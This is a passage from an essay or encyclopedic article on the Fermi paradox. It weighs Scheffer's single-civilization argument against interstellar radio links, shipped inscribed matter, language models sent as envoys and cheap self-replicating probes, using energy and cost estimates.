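Even if each galaxy has only one civilization, visitors could come from other galaxies. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) counts about 500 galaxies like ours close enough for a ship at a tenth of light speed to reach us within a billion years. If each had one civilization, perhaps 150 of them would have had time to colonize the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, also found that travel between galaxies makes Fermi's paradox considerably sharper. If each of these 150 civilizations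 independently had the worked example's 1 per cent chance of coming, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of no visitors. The other galaxies therefore weaken Scheffer's conclusion a good deal, unless their inhabitants are less likely to come than those of our own galaxy, which seems reasonable for a voyage of up to a billion years.

### Why nobody has called

Cheap travel can prevent colonization only if somebody tells each new civilization about the network before it sends out ships of its own, since a newcomer can't join a network it has never heard of. This leaves open why nobody has told us.

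Extraterrestrials may not know we are here. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) points out that leaks from our radio and television stations have announced us only to relatively nearby stars. In a network of 8,000 stations, the chance that one lies within 50 light-years, near enough to have heard our broadcasts and answered by now, is about 1 in 2,000. That is a good explanation of why nobody has answered, but not of why nobody was already watching, since oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life for some two billion years. Hippke considers planets with intelligent life certainly worth a probe, and perhaps all planets with any life. A civilization that hoped to recruit its possible rivals would have an even better reason to watch them.

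Alternatively, the hosts may not care about newcomers. Scheffer's abstract gives newcomers an incentive to join but mentions no incentive for the hosts to look for them. Centauri Dreams' *A SETI Reality Check* (2020) suggests that a species already in contact with others may cancel its expensive searches and improve its existing links instead. If a million societies arise over the galaxy's history, each lasting a million years, as the article supposes, a new one appears every 10,000 years or so, and a beacon meant to attract newcomers would have none to reach most of the time. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that an artificial intelligence would probably see an unrelated biological one as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it.

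Indifference explains the silence but undermines the rest of the argument, because if nobody invites the newcomers, some of them will colonize and the galaxy will have more than one civilization. To explain both the silence and a single civilization, we have to assume that the invitation comes late, when a society is nearly able to send ships to other stars. We haven't reached that point, so having heard nothing so far doesn't count against this assumption.

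Ferris's network is harder to reconcile with the silence. Its program includes instructions to search for new communicating worlds and "to keep querying worlds that have gone off line". The relays also reproduce themselves, so adding one takes almost no effort. A reader of the Centauri Dreams article concluded that the nearest should be no farther away than low Earth orbit. Another replied that a relay there would lack materials for repairs, and that it was more likely to be in the asteroid belt or beyond. Either way, there should be one in the solar system. Scheffer's argument doesn't imply this, because it involves stations built only where travellers want to go.

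### Comparison with the zoo hypothesis

The zoo hypothesis, proposed by the astronomer John Ball in 1973, also depends on a common policy. Its policy is more demanding, because everyone must deliberately refrain from sending us messages as well as from visiting. Scheffer's civilization only has to refrain from visiting, and it may do so simply because it isn't interested in paying for the trip. It doesn't need to hide its radio traffic, since we could hardly overhear it anyway. The zoo hypothesis does, however, directly explain why nobody has contacted us.

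The two also differ in where the common policy comes from. *Counting on Beauty* argues that any civilization that survives its technological adolescence will have learned respect for others, and so might leave less advanced species alone in a "galactic quarantine". Each civilization would have to learn this separately, whereas Scheffer offers an economic reason for civilizations to become one. The two ideas could be combined if cheap travel produces a single civilization, which then decides to leave young species alone. This would explain both the absence and the silence, but it is less probable than either idea alone because both have to be true.

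*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) asks why no old civilization seems to have left even a quiet automated station near us. It favors the explanation that none arose close enough, because this requires no coordination, secrecy or restraint among independent civilizations. That is a strong reason to doubt a treaty between a thousand separate societies, but a weaker one to doubt Scheffer's single civilization, which needs nearly all newcomers to join but no treaty once they have.

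## Challenges since 2001 from large messages, shipped data and cheap probes

The saving Scheffer claimed depends on the length of the message and the weight of the ship. A superintelligent mind might require far more than the 10¹⁶ bits in the earlier example, and a vehicle that carries only data or a small machine can be far lighter than a ship with living quarters. Either a longer message or a lighter ship could remove radio's advantage, and with it much of the reason to join a civilization that already has receiving stations.

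### Minds too large to send

In *Interstellar Information Transmission*, a post to an internet mailing list, Bradbury (2001) considered a superintelligence that has turned a planetary system into one computer powered by its star. Such a mind might hold more than 10⁴⁰ bits. Bradbury argued that no significant part of this could be sent between stars by radio or light, except between systems less than a light-year apart.

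The kilometre-wide dishes of the earlier example need 1.25 × 10⁻³ joules to send one bit across 10 light-years, so 10⁴⁰ bits would take about 1.2 × 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in roughly 1,000 years. Dishes ten times as wide would cut this to 38 days of the Sun's output, so energy alone doesn't rule the transmission out. Data rate is the bigger obstacle, because the formula behind these figures assumes unlimited bandwidth. Bradbury imagined aligning billions of lasers with as many receivers. If each of a billion lasers carried 10¹⁵ bits a second, a generous figure for visible light, the transmission would still take 300 million years.

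Bradbury thought this might resolve Fermi's paradox. A superintelligence would reproduce only when its star passed very close to another body that it could turn into a computer. Such encounters are rare, so advanced civilizations would spread far more slowly than light. Stars pass one another more often near the centres of galaxies, so those regions should go dark first as computers enclose their stars. He admitted that astronomers did not seem to be observing this.

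But a traveller need not send everything. A store of 10⁴⁰ bits has room for 10²⁴ minds of the size in the earlier example, and one of them could leave while the rest stayed at home. Bradbury allowed that something small, such as the design for a microscopic robot, could go by radio. He expected most members of a shared mind to stay because leaving would cut them off from nearly everything the others know, but an explanation that covers only most members does not satisfy non-exclusivity. His objection is stronger against the incentive to join the network, since a very large mind could neither move into it nor take in much of what other large minds know.

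Some conversational programs are much smaller than 10¹⁶ bits. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* (2024), Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed sending aliens a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human text. They say the recipients could learn a human language and question the model without waiting years for each answer. Meta's Llama-3-70B, at about 130 gigabytes, would take hundreds of years to send at 100 bits a second, a rate they consider realistic for an interstellar link with current technology. A model of a few gigabytes would take less than 20 years.

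They suggest compressing Llama to five gigabytes, which looks optimistic. It has 70 billion numerical parameters, so each would get little more than half a bit, and the senders would probably have to start with a smaller model. Sending five gigabytes, or 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, over 10 light-years between 100-metre dishes would take about $14,000 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. This differs somewhat from Scheffer's data travel, because the recipients would have to build the computer themselves and the model would not be sent back. But if something like it could serve as an envoy, even a civilization of enormous minds could afford to send one.

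### Shipping the data

Marchis and López-Francos also suggested putting a rugged computer with a language model aboard every space mission. Rose and Wright had made a stronger case for shipping information twenty years earlier. In *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication with an extraterrestrial civilization* (*Nature*, 2004), they argued that inscribed matter can be "strikingly more energy efficient" than a signal if speed is unimportant.

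Their 2006 talk, *ET Might Write, Not Radiate*, gives the calculation. A package that stores ρ bits per kilogram and travels at speed v has a kinetic energy per bit of

E = v²/(2ρ)

The energy needed to ship each bit of data does not depend on the distance, unlike the energy of a radio signal. Rose and Wright assumed a speed of one-thousandth of the speed of light and a storage density of 10²² bits per kilogram, roughly what could be achieved by placing single xenon atoms on a nickel surface. The package then carries 4.5 × 10⁻¹² joules of kinetic energy per bit, which they doubled to allow for the launch. They compared this with a radio link over 10,000 light-years between two dishes the size of Arecibo, with only 3 kelvin of noise. By the earlier formula, this link needs about 43,000 joules per bit at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. The package is about 5 × 10¹⁵ times more energy-efficient,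 but it takes ten million years to arrive, compared with 10,000 years for the signal.

The package also needs protection and brakes. Rose and Wright estimated that a tenth of the bacteria in a rock three metres in radius would survive cosmic rays for ten million years. Using that much rock as a shield multiplies the energy needed by 3.4 million, and braking with an efficient electric engine multiplies it by another 4.6. Rose, in *Cosmic Communications*, puts the remaining energy advantage of shipping over transmission at a factor of 10⁸. Because even a tiny message needs the heavy shield, shipping takes less energy at this distance only for messages longer than about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly the written contents of the Library of Congress. A mind of 10¹⁶ bits exceeds that length.

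Hippke, Paul Leyland and John Learned thought the heavy shield was unnecessary. In *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, they estimated that cosmic rays would displace fewer than 10¹¹ atoms a year in a cubic centimetre containing about 10²³. After a million years, at most one atom in a million would be out of place, and error-correcting codes could repair the data, as they do for a radio signal. Bacteria would be much harder to protect than data because they have to arrive alive.

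The three researchers assumed a density of 10²³ bits per gram, 10,000 times Rose and Wright's figure, using long chain molecules whose side groups encode the message. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would then deliver about 10¹¹ bits per joule, with its kinetic energy counted twice to cover braking. To match this over the 4.2 light-years to the nearest star, a sender would need apertures at both ends that are 1 kilometre wide for X-rays, 10 kilometres for visible lasers and 100 kilometres for microwaves. They found an important exception when the correspondents place metre-sized telescopes where their stars' gravity focuses incoming light. Light is then more energy-efficient than a fast probe out to distances of a few thousand light-years.

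For a single traveller over a short distance, whether a parcel or a radio message needs less energy depends on the size of the antennas. A one-kilogram parcel at 1 per cent of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹² joules. The radio message in the earlier example needs 28,000 times as much energy with 100-metre dishes, about three times as much with kilometre-wide dishes, and 3,600 times less with 10-kilometre dishes. The parcel takes 1,000 years to cover the 10 light-years, while the signal takes 10.

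These figures leave out braking. Stopping from 1 per cent of light speed with the electric engine that Rose and Wright assumed multiplies the launch mass by 4.4 million, so the parcel would need more energy than radio with any of these dishes. It could avoid this by flying ten times more slowly, or somebody at the destination could catch it. Bradbury, who favoured exchanging asteroid-sized packets of data, expected magnetic brakes at the receiving end to recover most of the launch energy. But a parcel that relies on such brakes needs a receiving station as much as a radio signal does, so its sender has the same reason to join whoever owns one.

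Hippke, Leyland and Learned judged parcels preferable when a sender wants to move more than 10²³ bits, or ten million minds of 10¹⁶ bits each, within a few centuries. At their storage density, a kilogram could hold ten billion such minds. Even Bradbury's 10⁴⁰ bits would fit into about 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid roughly five kilometres across. At 1 per cent of light speed, that mass would have only as much kinetic energy as the Sun radiates in a little over a second.

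Supporters of signals replied that slow delivery has drawbacks too. The SETI Institute astronomer Seth Shostak, in *Does ET Use Snail Mail?*, considered a recipient 100 light-years away. An array of widely separated dishes could aim at the inner part of the recipient's planetary system and use about a million times less energy than a dish like Arecibo. A laser could send 10 gigabits a second, though it would need ten trillion watts. At that rate a mind of 10¹⁶ bits would take 12 days to send and a century to arrive, while Rose and Wright's package would take 100,000 years. A shipped mind would not notice the wait, but its friends and plans at home would have to last that long.

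In *Message in a bottle*, Sullivan (2004) argued that energy per bit may not decide extraterrestrials' choice, because nobody understands the economics of our own planet well, let alone theirs. Scheffer had already counted the cost of antennas as well as energy, and in 2005 he proposed a way to reduce that cost. Centauri Dreams' *Deep Space Transmission Strategies* describes his design, a flat array of many small transmitters whose signals computers combine into one beam, or several beams in different directions. Mass-produced electronics would let it match NASA's Goldstone antenna, a 70-metre dish with a 500-kilowatt transmitter, at a quarter of the cost.

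The array can't receive, so it saves money only at the sending end. In the earlier illustration, that end costs about $180 million of the link's $270 million. If the same proportion held, the array would halve the link's total cost.

The more important half of Scheffer's cost claim therefore still holds. Moving a mind as data costs far less than moving a body, whether the data is sent by radio or as inscribed matter. Radio is the better choice for a traveller in a hurry or a sender with very large antennas, but it isn't always the cheapest.

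### When the ship is almost as cheap as the signal

A self-replicating probe doesn't need anyone at its destination, and machine intelligence could make one very small. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how small such probes could be and how many a civilization could send. They used a method they called exploratory engineering, which meant looking for designs that known physics allows. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. A one-gram acorn can build an oak that makes more acorns. A machine on an asteroid would have a harder job but better tools, so they allowed 30 grams for the replicator, including its artificial intelligence and its arms. Their upper limit was 500 tons, the weight of the replicator in a design Freitas published in 1980.

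In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, and the work takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes at every galaxy within reach. The probes must carry fuel for braking, which makes them much heavier than their contents. A 30-gram replicator launched at 80 per cent of light speed needs a 15-ton fusion rocket. Sending two of these probes to each of 760 million galaxies would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. Allowing for losses in the collectors and launchers, the launches would use six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-ton replicators, they would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

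Nobody has built any of these machines, but the wide gap between 30 grams and 500 tons leaves plenty of room for error. The consequences for Scheffer's argument are serious. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If each of those galaxies held one civilization, there would be an even chance of no visitors only if each civilization had less than about one chance in 3.7 million of sending a probe here.

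Probes within a single galaxy can be slower and simpler. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, which has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. The table compares this probe with other ways of crossing 10 light-years. The figures for vehicles exclude braking and losses at launch.

| Method | Energy | Travel time | What it needs at the destination |
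|---|---|---|---|
| Million-kilogram ship at 10% of light speed | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J | 100 years | Raw materials |
| Radio between 100-metre dishes | 1.25 × 10¹⁷ J | 10 years | A receiving station |
| Radio between 1-kilometre dishes | 1.25 × 10¹³ J | 10 years | A receiving station |
| One-kilogram parcel of data at 1% of light speed | 4.5 × 10¹² J | 1,000 years | Somebody to collect and run it |
| Ten-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 1,000 years | Raw materials |

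The probe needs less energy than the radio signal sent with 100-metre dishes, and only 3.6 times as much as the signal sent with kilometre-wide ones. Since nobody would be waiting to catch it, the probe would have to stop itself. With Rose and Wright's electric engine, travelling at a tenth of the speed and stopping would need about 2 × 10¹² joules, plus whatever the engine's own weight adds, and the journey would take 10,000 years. A mind could travel on board, because 10¹⁶ bits weigh almost nothing.

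The "huge incentive" to join that Scheffer described came from the high cost of physical colonization. If colonization starts with a ten-kilogram machine, most of that saving disappears, and the incentive to join then depends on speed and on what the other members offer.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, drew the opposite conclusion from Scheffer's own premise. Once a civilization's members are computers, Wiley argued, they can explore and colonize with the same ships. At each star they would settle and build the next generation of ships at the same time, so colonists would spread as fast as probes. Wiley estimated how many self-replicating probes should have reached our solar system with the equation

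Nᵣ = Nₛ · fᵣ · nᵣ · Gᵣ

Here Nₛ is the number of societies that have ever existed, counting each colony separately, which Wiley puts between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰. The fraction that send probes, fᵣ, is at least a tenth. Each of these societies sends between one and ten missions, nᵣ, and each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the galaxy, Gᵣ. The result is between 100 and 100 billion probes, which Wiley calls absurd and takes as a measure of how severe the paradox is.

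The estimate assumes that societies decide separately, which Scheffer denied. If one civilization sent one to ten missions and each reached every star, the same equation would give one to ten probes here. Joining would therefore greatly reduce the number of probes, but not to zero.

Wiley also answered Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway replicators. Filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, while the cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Engineers who can check every copy should do better than evolution. This comparison is reassuring for a single mission, but at the top of Wiley's range, 10¹¹ missions would involve 10²² replications, a million times as many as in a human body, and a failure could harm far more than one individual. Wiley also rejected the suggestion that mutant probes would hunt the others, arguing that the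 hunters could not overtake probes already flying outwards at full speed.

Ivliev's argument depends less on unlimited replication. It concerns civilizations whose artificial intelligence can run and expand industry in space without constant help from home, which Ivliev guesses humanity might achieve in 50 to 200 years. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, such a civilization could send one to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the kinetic energy would cost about $1.25 million a year. If each probe that arrived built two or three more, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

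Sergey Popov argued earlier in 2026 that rational artificial intelligence would make civilizations give up expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev accepts this but thinks a rational civilization would still want backups. It should make them whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, Ivliev expects at least some civilizations to expand.

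Joining a network would satisfy much of the same desire, since a member could store copies of itself at stations around other stars, where they would arrive in years instead of millennia. This is a good reply to Ivliev's inequality, which shows that backups are worth having but not that each civilization must build its own. A society would still want independent copies if it distrusted its hosts, feared that one disaster might destroy the whole network, or wanted to examine planets the network had never visited. With probes this cheap, it could join the network and send its own probes as well.

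Cheap probes also blur the distinction between joining and colonizing. Bradbury described a small probe that would carry just enough machinery to build a receiving antenna, then download any other designs it needed by radio. Receiving stations would then cost little more than the probes that built them. Ivliev estimated that probes at 1 per cent of light speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so the first civilization could have stations almost everywhere before a second one appeared. Such an early spread makes it more plausible that each galaxy has at most one advanced civilization. But cheap stations also remove the expense that might have limited the network to a few thousand of them, which makes it harder to explain why none is here.

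A probe may already be in the solar system. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, note that a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But they reject Hart's and Tipler's conclusion, because people have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits. Ivliev also allows that probes might be too small for us to have detected. No survey so far could have detected a dormant ten-kilogram machine in the asteroid belt.
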